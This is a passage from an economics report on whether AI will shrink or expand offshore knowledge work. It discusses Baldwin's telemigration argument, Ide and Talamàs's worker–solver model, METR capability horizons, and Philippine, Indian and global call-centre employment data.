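Baldwin's argument also assumes that wages abroad will stay low after AI makes workers there more productive. *The International Price of Remote Work* (Brinatti, Cravino and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for this. It uses the profiles of 100,023 workers on a large online marketplace in 2019 and 2020. The worker and the employer were in different countries for 87% of the jobs in the sample.

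Indian workers earned on average a third of what Americans did, even though they competed for the same jobs. Pay rose with the income of the worker's country, but not steeply. Workers in a country ten times as rich earned an estimated 66% more. Test scores, experience and occupation did not explain the gap, but exchange rates suggest that local conditions did. When a country's currency lost 10% of its value against the dollar, workers there lowered their dollar wages by only about 2%, so their pay in local money rose by about 8%. Remote workers appear to compare an online job with what they could earn nearby, so their pay may rise only slowly as AI improves their work.

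However, the wage gap on this marketplace was smaller than in the earlier example, so distance costs could more easily cancel the savings. If the worker abroad earned $10 instead of $6, settling the disputed bill would cost $30 even with AI tools, and the firm would have no reason to send the work abroad.

A worker's wage also fell by about 7.4% when the wages of their foreign competitors fell by 10%. Telemigration may therefore lower American freelancers' pay even if they keep their jobs.

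### More output from fewer workers

The main objection to Baldwin's view is that a tool that helps each worker do more also lets a company employ fewer workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that the software company could answer the same number of questions with about 12% fewer hours of work. They had no data on its overall demand for labour, so they could not tell whether the company cut jobs, moved more work to the Philippines or answered more questions.

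Their result can be combined with Baldwin and Dingel's estimate for India. Suppose 18% more work goes there, but AI lets each worker do 15% more. India then gains about 60,000 jobs, an increase of less than 3%, instead of 420,000. If AI raised output per worker by more than 18%, India would have fewer of these jobs despite doing more of America's work.

Baldwin's earlier work largely assumed that this problem would not arise. In *Globotics and development*, he and Rikard Forslid supposed that digital technology makes services much cheaper to trade but hardly reduces the labour they require. In 2024 he still argued that generative AI "doesn't automate" and cannot work on its own. Intercom's Fin shows that this is no longer true of customer service. IMA India reports his more recent view that, if a task still needs a human, it may make sense to employ that person in a lower-wage country. This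 agrees with the earlier cost-per-case calculation, in which the cheapest backup for AI was offshore, but it leaves open how many people the backup would need.

He also replies that growing demand may make up for the labour saved, as it did in 19th-century manufacturing. He adds that office workers may use the time AI saves to do better work, because they always have unfinished tasks and hasty compromises to return to. Both replies are plausible for a consultant's report but less convincing for help with a lost password, since cheaper help will not lead customers to forget more passwords.

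Jeff Fettes, whose company sells AI to call centres, makes a similar case in Contact Center Pipeline. He argues that AI removes the "friction" of offshore work, such as unfamiliar computer systems and unclear procedures, rather than the jobs. But he also expects AI and self-service to handle high-volume, repetitive tasks, which make up much of what offshore centres do.

Online freelancing should be one of the first places where Baldwin's tidal wave appears, because clients there already hire across borders and can replace a worker within days. Betai and Chen examined one such marketplace from 2022 to 2024, comparing skills AI can perform well with skills it cannot. After the release of ChatGPT, the number of contracts going to developing countries fell by 34% for a skill with average exposure to AI, while workers in developed countries saw no significant change. Clients who kept hiring bought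 fewer jobs but paid more for each, which suggests that they gave the simple tasks to AI and sent only the harder ones abroad.

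## The case that the outcome depends on how capable AI is

People who expect AI to replace offshore workers and people who expect it to bring them more work could both be right, at different levels of AI ability. In *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (2025), Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, economists at IESE Business School in Barcelona, predict that AI with the knowledge of a routine office worker will weaken offshoring, while AI with the knowledge of an expert will strengthen it.

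Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's condition for moving work abroad compares costs one task at a time. Ide and Talamàs instead model who answers whose questions, and they allow people to change roles when AI arrives.

### Workers and solvers

The theory builds on Ide and Talamàs's (2025) model of a single economy in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. Everyone has a level of knowledge, z, between 0 and 1, and can solve that share of problems. Someone with z = 0.6 can solve the easiest 60%. People who know less become workers, who handle cases, while those who know most become solvers, who spend all their time on the workers' questions.

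Each question takes a fraction h of the time that a worker spends on a case, whether or not the solver knows the answer. Workers ask about a share 1 − z of their cases, so the number of workers a solver can support is:

**n = 1 / (h(1 − z))**

Suppose answering a question takes half as long as handling a case, so h = 0.5. A solver can then support five workers with z = 0.6, because 1 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 5, or ten workers with z = 0.8, because 1 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 10. Better workers ask fewer questions, so one solver can support a team that handles more cases.

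The five workers and the solver also get more done together than they would separately. The workers solve three of their five cases and ask the solver about the other two, which takes up all her time. If her knowledge is 0.9, she can answer three-quarters of those questions, and the team solves 4.5 cases on average. The same six people would solve 3.9 if they worked alone.

### Basic and advanced AI

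Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that any firm can rent. Each agent can do exactly what a person with a certain level of knowledge can, including working alone. They call the AI "basic" if its knowledge matches that of people who were workers before it arrived, and "advanced" if it matches that of people who were solvers.

The dividing line depends on the population. If knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and h = 0.5, the bottom 76% of people in the model are workers and the top 24% are solvers. AI with knowledge of 0.6 is therefore basic, and AI with 0.8 is advanced. The table shows people's pay in this example, calculated from the model's equations, where 1 is the value of one solved case.

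| Person's knowledge | Pay before AI | Pay with basic AI (0.6) | Pay with advanced AI (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Basic AI makes routine work cheap. The best experts switch from helping people to supervising AI agents, and firms promote others to take their place. In the example, people with knowledge levels between 0.64 and 0.76 move from routine work to solving problems. The least knowledgeable workers lose because they compete with AI and because the people who now help them know less than the experts who left.

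Advanced AI moves some people the other way, from solving problems back to routine work. It competes with the weaker human solvers, and those with knowledge between 0.76 and 0.80 make this switch. It also answers the questions of the least knowledgeable workers, often better than their previous solvers could, so those workers' pay rises.

In both cases, people whose knowledge equals the AI's are worse off, because a firm can rent a perfect replacement. The most knowledgeable people gain as long as their knowledge exceeds the AI's.

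### The same model with two regions

*The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* models the world as a rich region and a poorer one. Before AI, the rich region exports problem-solving and the poorer one exports routine work. For example, workers in Manila answer calls and pass the difficult ones to engineers in California. All the computing power is in the rich region, but firms in both regions can use AI agents.

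Suppose an engineer in California with a knowledge level of 0.9 supports five agents in Manila with a level of 0.6. Basic AI with the same knowledge as the agents can take over their work, and the engineer can supervise five AI agents instead. The people in Manila then need someone else to ask for help, so the most knowledgeable of them start solving problems for the others. The rich region sells less problem-solving abroad and buys less routine work, so the old pattern of trade weakens.

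The pattern could even reverse. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* explains that the poorer region could begin to export problem-solving if enough of its people move up to more skilled work. For example, a specialist in Bangalore might handle cases that an American company's AI agents can't resolve.

Advanced AI gives the rich region a large new supply of problem-solving. An AI solver with knowledge of 0.8 can support five workers with knowledge of 0.6. Firms look for these workers in the poorer region, which strengthens the old pattern. Baldwin similarly predicts that AI will make workers abroad more attractive to employers in rich countries.

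Offshore work lost to basic AI does not return to people in the rich region, who supervise the AI agents but do not take the calls. In the model, everyone in Manila still has some kind of job.

Ide and Talamàs predict the direction of these changes but not their size. The paper's charts come from simulations, and the *Replication Code* (2025) uses no outside data.

### Restricting autonomous AI

The AI discussed so far is autonomous, meaning it can carry out whole tasks by itself. A government might instead allow AI only to advise people. In the one-economy model, some computing power would then go unused, and the price of computing power would fall to zero. In the example, the least knowledgeable workers would earn 0.60 with basic AI as an adviser and 0.80 with advanced AI, roughly twice what they earn alongside autonomous AI. Total output would be lower, and so would the pay of the best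 experts, who could no longer hand routine work to AI.

Differences in how much AI does on its own could explain why findings differ on whom it helps. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains among novices, but their tool only suggested replies. Evidence that AI mainly helps experts tends to come from software that does routine work itself. In slides for the Bank of Spain, Ide and Talamàs propose that researchers measure an AI system's "action quotient" as well as its intelligence.

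With two regions, the effects of the restriction depend heavily on who imposes it. Ide and Talamàs find that a worldwide restriction shifts the benefits of AI towards lower-skilled workers, while a ban in the poorer region alone does little for them and harms that region's most knowledgeable people. This is probably because a Philippine ban, for example, would not stop AI agents in the United States from competing with Philippine call centres, but would stop Philippine experts from using AI agents as cheap staff.

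Ide and Talamàs told a conference in Vienna in May 2025 that only countries with computing power can meaningfully regulate AI's autonomy. That would leave India and the Philippines with little control over the technology that most threatens their call centres. The conclusion relies heavily on assuming that the poorer region has no computing power of its own.

### The price of computing power

Advanced AI could both do routine work and answer questions, but firms in the model still hire more people abroad because AI is expensive. Ide and Talamàs assume that there are always more cases than people and AI agents together can handle. An AI agent can therefore always be put to work alone, so renting one costs as much as it could produce that way. In the example, an advanced AI agent costs 0.80, while a person with knowledge of 0.6 costs 0.67. Firms therefore do better when the person does the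 routine work and asks the AI for help.

The economist Luis Garicano, whose earlier work on hierarchies is the basis of the model, drops this assumption in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). He describes a glut in which there is more computing power than useful work for it, so its price falls to zero. If the AI is both autonomous and expert, it then performs most tasks and people contribute nothing, an outcome he labels "full dystopia (or utopia?)". If it can only advise, everyone works with it and wages become more equal. In an extension of their own model, Ide and Talamàs also find that a glut leaves everyone who knows less than the AI unemployed, while the remaining people solve the problems that AI cannot.

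Customer service looks closer to the glut, since making help cheaper does little to increase the number of customers who need it. In the earlier call-centre example, AI cost a quarter as much per case as a worker abroad, but the advanced case holds only if AI costs more than the worker. If AI is both advanced and cheap, offshore workers lose the routine work too, and the prediction that offshoring will grow is wrong.

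Prices may differ in other kinds of office work. A long programming task can use far more computing than a phone call. Companies also always have more software they would like to build, so the model's assumption of endless projects is more plausible for software work.

### AI that does not know when it is stuck

In the model, a worker who cannot solve a problem recognizes this and asks for help, but AI agents sometimes give a wrong answer without detecting the error. A careful employer might therefore have a person check every case, which would considerably change the economics of using AI.

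If checking a case takes as long as answering a question, a solver with h = 0.5 can supervise only 1 / 0.5 = 2 AI agents, instead of the five she could support if they asked only when stuck. With her knowledge of 0.9, she and the two agents would solve 1.8 cases. At the model's price, the agents would cost 1.2, leaving 0.6 to pay her, but she could earn 0.9 by working alone, so nobody would use the AI in this way.

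Basic AI could still be worth using where its work is quick to check. Software tests can check some programs automatically, but finding out whether an AI agent was right to refuse an insurance claim is much harder. Basic AI may therefore take over routine programming before routine claims, even if it is equally good at both.

### Knowledge on a single scale

The model also puts all problems on one scale of difficulty, so an AI agent that can solve a hard problem can solve every easier one. But Murugan and colleagues describe frontier AI as "jagged", meaning much better at some tasks than at others. An agent might calculate a complicated tax refund correctly but fail to identify why the customer is angry. A company could use the agent to advise an offshore worker on the refund while the worker deals with the customer. No single value of z would describe that arrangement.

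Even if capability is measured on a single scale, the same AI could be basic in one country and advanced in another. Ide and Talamàs point out that people need more knowledge to become problem-solvers where the population is more knowledgeable or communication technology is better. If that threshold were 0.76 in one country and 0.60 in another, AI with knowledge of 0.70 would be basic in the first, moving people into problem-solving, and advanced in the second, moving them into routine work.

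Murugan and colleagues compared 141 countries and found that jobs in high-income countries are substantially more exposed to AI than jobs in low-income countries. These national averages do not settle which case applies to offshore work, because a country where most people farm or do manual work can have low exposure overall even if its call centres are as exposed as any in the world.

### Wages, promotions and payments abroad

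In the model, wages adjust until each person is worth hiring, so everyone has a job, and people change roles immediately. In reality, a call-centre agent in Manila who loses routine work to AI would have to find an employer willing to pay for her judgement, and might need years of experience first. Each person in the model also has a fixed amount of knowledge, so the model cannot show whether people would still learn to be solvers if AI took the routine jobs in which they used to learn.

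*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) suggests that firms may cut hiring more readily outside their home country, where they face less social pressure. The model also leaves out laws that require work to stay in a particular place.

Where computing power is located determines who earns the money firms pay for AI. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) models a country whose local services buy AI agents from abroad. Firms there switch to agents when agents are cheaper than local staff, but the payments leave the country. In a version based on Brazil, buying slightly more foreign AI lowers the value the country produces, at constant prices, if the supplier's bargaining share is above about 0.15. This is true however little the agents cost the supplier to run.

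That result concerns services for local customers rather than exports, so it adds to the risk for countries such as India. They could lose foreign clients to AI while their own banks and shops start sending money abroad to pay for AI. Two-region models in which everyone stays employed probably understate such losses.

### Which case describes late 2026

The best-known measure of how much AI agents can do alone is the "time horizon" from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. It is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling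 about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

Offshore support cases, such as the 40-minute chats that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, are short by comparison. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Difficulty increased much more between 30 minutes and five hours. If customer service follows the same pattern, AI that can handle a three-minute query should soon manage most half-hour ones. But software tasks don't involve dealing with upset customers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

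A horizon also doesn't measure reliability beyond the 50% mark. If an AI agent completes half of a set of tasks and always refers the rest to a solver, its z for that set is 0.5, and one solver with h = 0.5 can support four such agents. An employer who wanted fewer referrals would have to give the agents shorter tasks.

The growth rate is more certain than the number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were consistently too high or too low. In that case, the true figure for an estimated horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

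Real work may be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These estimates are extrapolations rather than METR's direct results, but the comparison is a good reason not to assume that an AI agent can replace an offshore programmer for 27 hours at a stretch.

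AI also does worse where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These are far from typical offshore tasks, but deciding whether to make an exception for a customer also takes judgement.

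AI in late 2026 therefore seems advanced in programming with checkable results, and basic or worse in work that depends on judgement. Customer service fits the basic case better, since AI already resolves many routine queries on its own and passes the rest to people. The model would then predict less offshoring of routine calls and more offshore staff handling exceptions, though there may not be enough of these jobs for everyone who used to handle routine calls.

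Programming should fit the advanced case, in which less experienced programmers abroad get more work because AI can answer their questions. But they would get more work only if AI costs more per hour than a junior programmer in India. If AI can do the routine programming for less, clients have little reason to pay a junior programmer to do it with AI's help.

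## Have jobs in the outsourcing countries fallen?

Counts of offshore workers give conflicting evidence on whether their jobs are disappearing, partly because they cover different people. The Philippine outsourcing industry reports more workers than ever, though it is adding them more slowly, and India's largest software companies employ slightly more people than they did a year ago. But call-centre employment worldwide has been falling for two years. It is clearer that the jobs are not returning to rich countries, because call-centre employment has been falling there too.

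### The Philippine industry's count

The most widely quoted figures come from IBPAP, the trade association for call centres, back offices and software companies in the Philippines. It estimates that the industry had about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion in revenue in 2025. Most of these people work in call centres and related back-office operations, which have their own association. It counted 1.68 million workers in 2025, up from 1.62 million a year earlier, and forecasts 1.73 million for 2026 (Newsbytes.PH, 2026).

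Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, uses IBPAP's figures to argue that AI has not displaced offshore workers. According to Rogelberg, he notes that employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled. He explains this with the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who saw that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. If AI makes each call cheaper, companies may pay for many more calls. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour becomes easier to trade between countries when AI helps people with language, an explanation closer to Baldwin's.

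However, more than half of the increase since 2016 came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and growth has slowed since. Employment grew 8.4% in 2022, according to IBPAP, but only 3.7% in 2025. Daily Tribune's *IT-BPM sector posts strong growth in 2025, eyes nearly 2M jobs* (2026) gave IBPAP's year-end estimate of about 80,000 new jobs in 2025, but the figures published in June 2026 imply about 67,000.

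Slok's explanation also depends on the number of calls, which none of these figures measure. Call-centre revenue rose 6.9% in 2025 while employment rose 4%, so revenue per worker rose about 3%. This could be because AI helped people handle more calls, because prices rose, or because companies sold more specialised services. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, writes that revenue is growing faster than employment because outsourcing companies are automating more and clients increasingly pay for results instead of hours.

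In July 2026, IBPAP cut its employment forecast for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million workers. The low end would be fewer than in 2025. IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, blamed the rapid adoption of AI, changes in what clients buy and stronger foreign competition, according to Metrobank's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets*.

The economist JC Punongbayan thinks the cut looks worse than it is. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), he calculates that the old target required growth of about 9.6% a year, so IBPAP was partly correcting an ambitious forecast. The new best case requires about 4%, close to the recent rate. But he warns against Slok's conclusion, because an industry can grow while AI displaces some of its workers, and it might have hired more people without AI. American proposals to restrict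 foreign call centres could also be discouraging some clients.

### Problems with the Philippine figures

The government counts far fewer workers in the industry than IBPAP does. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *2021 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* (2023) recorded 849,058, while IBPAP's figures imply about 1.45 million for that year. The official survey for 2022 showed employment growing by only 0.7% (The Manila Times, 2025), compared with IBPAP's 8.4%, reported in *IT-BPM beats 2022 revenue, jobs targets* (Desiderio, 2023).

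The official survey leaves out informal businesses. *AI in the Philippine Information Technology and Business Process Management Sector* (U, Agner and colleagues, 2025) suggests that IBPAP's choice of sample firms may also explain the difference. A trade association probably hears more from members that are expanding than from companies that have closed, and the number of establishments in the official survey fell by 7.3% in 2022.

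Another official survey raises the same doubt. It found 1.38 million workers in all administrative and support services in August 2024, including security guards, cleaners and travel agents as well as call-centre staff (BusinessWorld, 2026). Yet the call-centre association counted 1.62 million workers that year in its part of the industry alone. Some of them may work in small establishments, or in companies that the government classifies elsewhere, but IBPAP's total could well be too high, though its growth rate could still be right. None of these official figures covers 2025 or 2026, so they cannot show whether employment has fallen since.

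Layoffs can also be hard to see. Philippine law lets an employer suspend workers for up to six months without dismissing them, which people in the industry call "floating status". Ammachchi reports that Wipro put about 400 people in Cebu on floating status in late 2025, and that the American company TTEC allegedly did the same to at least 1,500. Former TTEC employees said that the phone company Verizon had ended its contract with TTEC. It is unclear whether AI played a role. If companies still count suspended workers as employees, employment figures will show such losses late.

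IBPAP also surveyed its members about AI. U and colleagues report that about two-thirds were introducing AI tools, 8% had cut staff and 13% had added staff. But these are shares of companies, not jobs, so cuts at a few large employers could outweigh hiring at many small ones.

### Call-centre employment worldwide

Call-centre employment is shrinking worldwide, according to Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data. Its *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that the number of call-centre workers has fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. The estimates are based largely on people's public online career profiles, adjusted for workers who are less likely to have one. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

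The decline in call-centre employment started in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office and administrative work. Since ChatGPT's release, it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. A general economic slowdown is therefore a less likely cause, since it should have hurt other office jobs too. There could still be other causes specific to call centres, such as customers preferring apps to phone calls.

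The research firm Cavell is more optimistic, according to *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026). It expects the number of human agents to grow from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million by 2029, though it also thinks automation will prevent another 1.9 million jobs from being created. The growth is a forecast, whereas Revelio Labs estimates what has already happened.

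| Publisher | Workers covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBPAP | Everyone in the Philippine outsourcing industry, including managers and programmers | Trade association's estimate from a sample of companies | 1.89 million in 2025, up 3.7% |
| Philippine Statistics Authority | The same industry, formal businesses only | Government survey | About 855,000 in 2022, up 0.7% |
| Revelio Labs | People in call-centre jobs worldwide | Online career profiles, adjusted for gaps | 5.3% below the December 2023 peak |
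| Cavell | Human call-centre agents worldwide | Research firm's estimate and forecast | 15.3 million in 2025, 16.8 million by 2029 |

### How both counts can be right

The Philippines has a small share of the world's call-centre jobs, so a gain of 100,000 there would hardly change the global trend. Suppose there were 16 million call-centre workers worldwide at the peak, 1.6 million of them in the Philippines. A fall of 5.3% would mean about 850,000 fewer jobs. If the Philippines gained 100,000 over the same period, the rest of the world would have lost 950,000 out of 14.4 million, or 6.6%.

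Some of the jobs the Philippines gained may have come from smaller competitors. Jamaica's industry association brought back its founding president in July 2026 to help revive the sector, and Sharma (2026), in *QA*, describes a plan to win back 10,000 outsourcing jobs. The jobs Jamaica lost may not have gone to the Philippines, but they show that employment can fall in one offshore country while it grows in another.

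The two counts also treat a change of role differently. If a company in Manila turns ten call-centre agents into accountants or AI trainers, IBPAP still counts ten workers, while Revelio Labs counts ten fewer people in call-centre jobs. This could matter because the Philippine industry says it is moving into more specialised work.

Still, the Philippines is a middle-income country, and Revelio Labs finds that call-centre employment has stalled or fallen in that group. Either the Philippines is doing better than similar countries, or one of the counts is wrong. Online profiles probably miss many call-centre workers, and people often update them late. IBPAP's figures come from an association that promotes the industry. Revelio Labs at least applies the same method across countries and occupations, so its comparison of call centres with other office work deserves more trust than the exact 5.3%.

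### Unemployment rates

In *Where is the AI jobs shock*, Slok (2026) also argues from national unemployment. He reasons that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, the damage would appear first in India and the Philippines. Instead, unemployment has fallen since 2021, to about 6% in India and 5% in the Philippines.

These rates would barely change even if many offshore workers lost their jobs. About 48.9 million people had jobs in the Philippines in 2023, according to U and colleagues' figures, so IBPAP's figure of 1.9 million workers is less than 4% of the total. If the country's call centres had lost 5.3% of their 1.68 million staff, the same fall as in the worldwide count, and none of those people had found other work, unemployment would have been about 5.2% instead of 5%. Ordinary changes elsewhere in the economy could easily hide a rise that small.

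The effect would be even smaller in India. In *AI冲击亚洲外包产业*, an article for the Chinese news site The Paper, Huang (2026) puts the country's outsourcing workforce at nearly 6 million, just over 1% of all workers. If a tenth of these outsourcing workers lost their jobs and stayed unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points.

Most of those affected would not stay unemployed anyway. Someone who loses a call-centre job in Cebu and starts driving a motorcycle taxi counts as employed. A graduate who would have joined the call centre but returns to college isn't looking for work, so she doesn't count as unemployed either. Starting the comparison in 2021 also makes later unemployment figures look better, because the pandemic had pushed unemployment up.

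*Artificial intelligence as a labor market shock*, a paper by researchers at Ashoka University in India, concludes that national unemployment cannot reveal the effects of language models in the short run. Countries more exposed to AI already seemed to be on a different path before 2018, so it is hard to blame AI for later differences. The paper recommends using data on companies, industries and tasks instead.

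### India's software companies

India's large technology companies publish their staff numbers every quarter, so the totals are less open to dispute. The five largest together added 17 people in April–December 2025, compared with 17,764 in the same months of 2024, according to People Matters' *TCS to Wipro*. Hiring then recovered, and the five added 16,055 people in April–September 2026, as Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports.

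Neither result reliably indicates a trend. The net figure of 17 includes an unusually large cut at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the biggest of the five. Experts quoted in *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026) doubt that the recovery means steady demand is back. The table shows the three companies with comparable figures.

| Company | Staff, September 2025 | Staff, September 2026 | Staff growth, July–September 2026 | Revenue growth in the same quarter |
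|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 593,314 | 598,056 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Infosys | 331,991 | 332,542 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| HCLTech | 226,640 | 230,339 | 2.9% | 2.3% |

The figures come from company results reported by several outlets, and the revenue growth figures are from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). Over the year, the three companies together added about 9,000 people, or 0.8%. These totals include staff outside India.

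In the year to March 2026, managers at these companies told investors that revenue no longer depended on adding people, according to Zerodha's *Has AI broken the Indian IT model*. In the latest quarter, however, staff grew faster than revenue at all three companies. HCLTech did much of the hiring. IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026) reports that it hired 6,136 new graduates that quarter, up from 1,056 the quarter before, when its workforce shrank by 3,292. A large graduate intake can easily push staff growth above revenue growth for a few months.

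AI is only one of the things holding back hiring. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) blames economic uncertainty and political conflict as well as clients' demands for lower prices because of AI. Some of the gains from AI have also gone into profits. Dhruvaraj's *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (2026) reports that higher productivity helped TCS keep its operating margin at 24% and Infosys keep its at 21%.

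### The cuts at TCS

TCS announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 2% of its staff, roughly 12,200 people. In the next quarter its workforce fell by 19,755, from 613,069 to 593,314. Outlook Business' *TCS Cut Nearly 20,000 Jobs in Q2, Union Alleges Forced Resignations* (2025) reports that the union NITES accused the company of forcing people to resign. TCS said it had released only about 6,000 people, mostly at middle and senior levels, and had hired 18,500, according to Storyboard18's *TCS to ‘release with care’ mid-level staff*.

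If both of TCS's statements are true, about 38,000 people left that quarter, 32,000 of them for reasons other than the official cuts. TCS reported a yearly attrition rate of 13.3% in September 2026. At that rate, about 20,000 people would leave in an ordinary quarter, so some 12,000 departures remain unexplained. This fits the union's accusation, but people may also have resigned because they expected to be cut next.

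The job cuts at TCS do not show how much work AI had taken over. By September 2026, the company had regained about 4,700 of the jobs but still had 15,000 fewer than in June 2025.

### Companies' own offices abroad

The large contractors employ only a minority of India's offshore workers. TCS, Infosys and HCLTech have about 1.16 million staff between them, less than a fifth of Huang's figure of nearly 6 million. Many of the others work directly for foreign companies, in offices the industry calls global capability centres. American Express's old accounting centre in New Delhi was an early example. Newer centres tend to do more complex work, including data analysis, finance and product development.

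Clients' own offshore centres can make offshoring look weaker than it is. When a client replaces its Indian contractor with its own office in Bangalore, the contractor's headcount falls, but India may not lose any jobs. A fall in contractors' headcount is therefore evidence of lost offshore work only if the clients' own centres have not grown by as much.

In the Philippines, where such centres are newer, they have created more than 20,000 jobs, according to Ammachchi. That is about 1% of IBPAP's total, so they could not yet make up for a serious decline in call centre jobs. Foreign companies also cut their own staff. Huang reports that Oracle laid off 12,000 people in India in April 2026 while increasing its investment in AI.

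Michael McCullough, whose company KMC Solutions supplies office space in the Philippines, calls these centres the next wave of outsourcing. He stands to gain from their growth, yet he guesses that they will absorb only 10% to 30% of existing outsourcing workers. He expects many of the others to end up in gig work or hotel jobs.

### Where call-centre workers go

Revelio Labs tracked call-centre workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success (helping business clients to use a product) or software and data work. These are the jobs that are still growing, and their median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

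This counts against Ide and Talamàs's theory that basic AI moves the most knowledgeable offshore workers from routine cases into solving problems, because few people make that move. The true share may be even lower than 10.8%, because people who find no new job may not update their profiles.

On the other hand, call centres have always had high turnover, and most people who left before ChatGPT presumably didn't become programmers either. Without the same figure for earlier years, it is impossible to tell whether AI has made the better jobs harder to reach. A count of people who changed employers may also miss workers promoted inside a call-centre company. But returning to call-centre work is becoming harder, as employment in the sector shrinks in many of these countries.

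### Hiring of beginners

A company with high turnover can shrink without layoffs if it hires fewer beginners. The Philippines would be a good place to look for this, because it produces about 850,000 graduates a year and call centres give many of them their first job. But no one has published figures on the industry's workers by age, according to The Manila Times' *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO* (2026).

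The column relies instead on a man it calls Jose, who spent more than a decade at a large outsourcing company. From about 2022, the company automated his department's reports on agents' performance. It stopped hiring from outside and moved people between departments, and by 2025 it had eliminated half of his department. Jose says the company officially recorded the losses as redundancies and never mentioned automation. If that is common, government records of layoffs will understate AI's effect, but one man's account cannot show how common it is. The country's call centres still added 60,000 jobs in 2025.

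In India, the largest companies are hiring beginners again. *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that TCS hired 10,000 graduates in July–September 2026. Its total staff grew by only 4,458, so the number of other employees must have fallen by more than 5,000. Together with the cuts to middle and senior staff in 2025, this suggests that TCS is replacing experienced people with lower-paid beginners. Ide and Talamàs predict something similar when AI is advanced, because it can answer beginners' questions in place of their seniors. But companies have long hired graduates to save money, and a single quarter's hiring is weak evidence about the effect of AI.

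### Have the jobs come home?

Revelio Labs finds that call-centre employment began to fall in high-income countries before it fell elsewhere. If offshore work were returning to rich countries on a large scale, employment in the same occupations should be growing there.

The American figures are similar. The number of customer service representatives in the United States has fallen 3.7% since 2023, from 2,859,000 to 2,753,000, according to official data cited in Contact Center Pipeline (2026). A consultancy quoted there thinks the true decline may be closer to 10%. These representatives do the kind of work that companies most often send to Manila, though not all of them work in call centres.

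Some of the 106,000 lost American jobs may have moved abroad, as Baldwin would expect. Philippine call centres gained about 60,000 jobs in 2025, and the United States is their largest foreign market. Employment totals cannot show whether Filipino agents now take calls that Americans used to answer. Such moves could explain why call-centre jobs fell first in rich countries, but not why the worldwide total fell.

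If entry-level work were returning to the United States, young Americans would be likely candidates for it, but they are finding entry-level work harder to get. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied payroll records up to June 2026. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers in less exposed jobs. Punongbayan notes that the gap came mainly from weaker hiring. The Stanford researchers describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI was the cause.

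The Manila Times column cites a similar pattern in Stanford's *2026 AI Index Report*. Employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its 2022 peak, while employment of older developers kept rising. Customer support showed a similar split by age. The growth in older developers is consistent with some programming work returning to experienced Americans, but there is no sign that beginners' jobs have returned.

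Call centres can cut jobs by hiring less, because many of their staff leave each year. In the United States, annual turnover is about 30% to 45%, and employers need to fill more than 750,000 customer service jobs a year just to replace leavers, according to Contact Center Pipeline. They can therefore cut 100,000 jobs over several years without dismissing anyone, and the loss falls on applicants who never get an offer.

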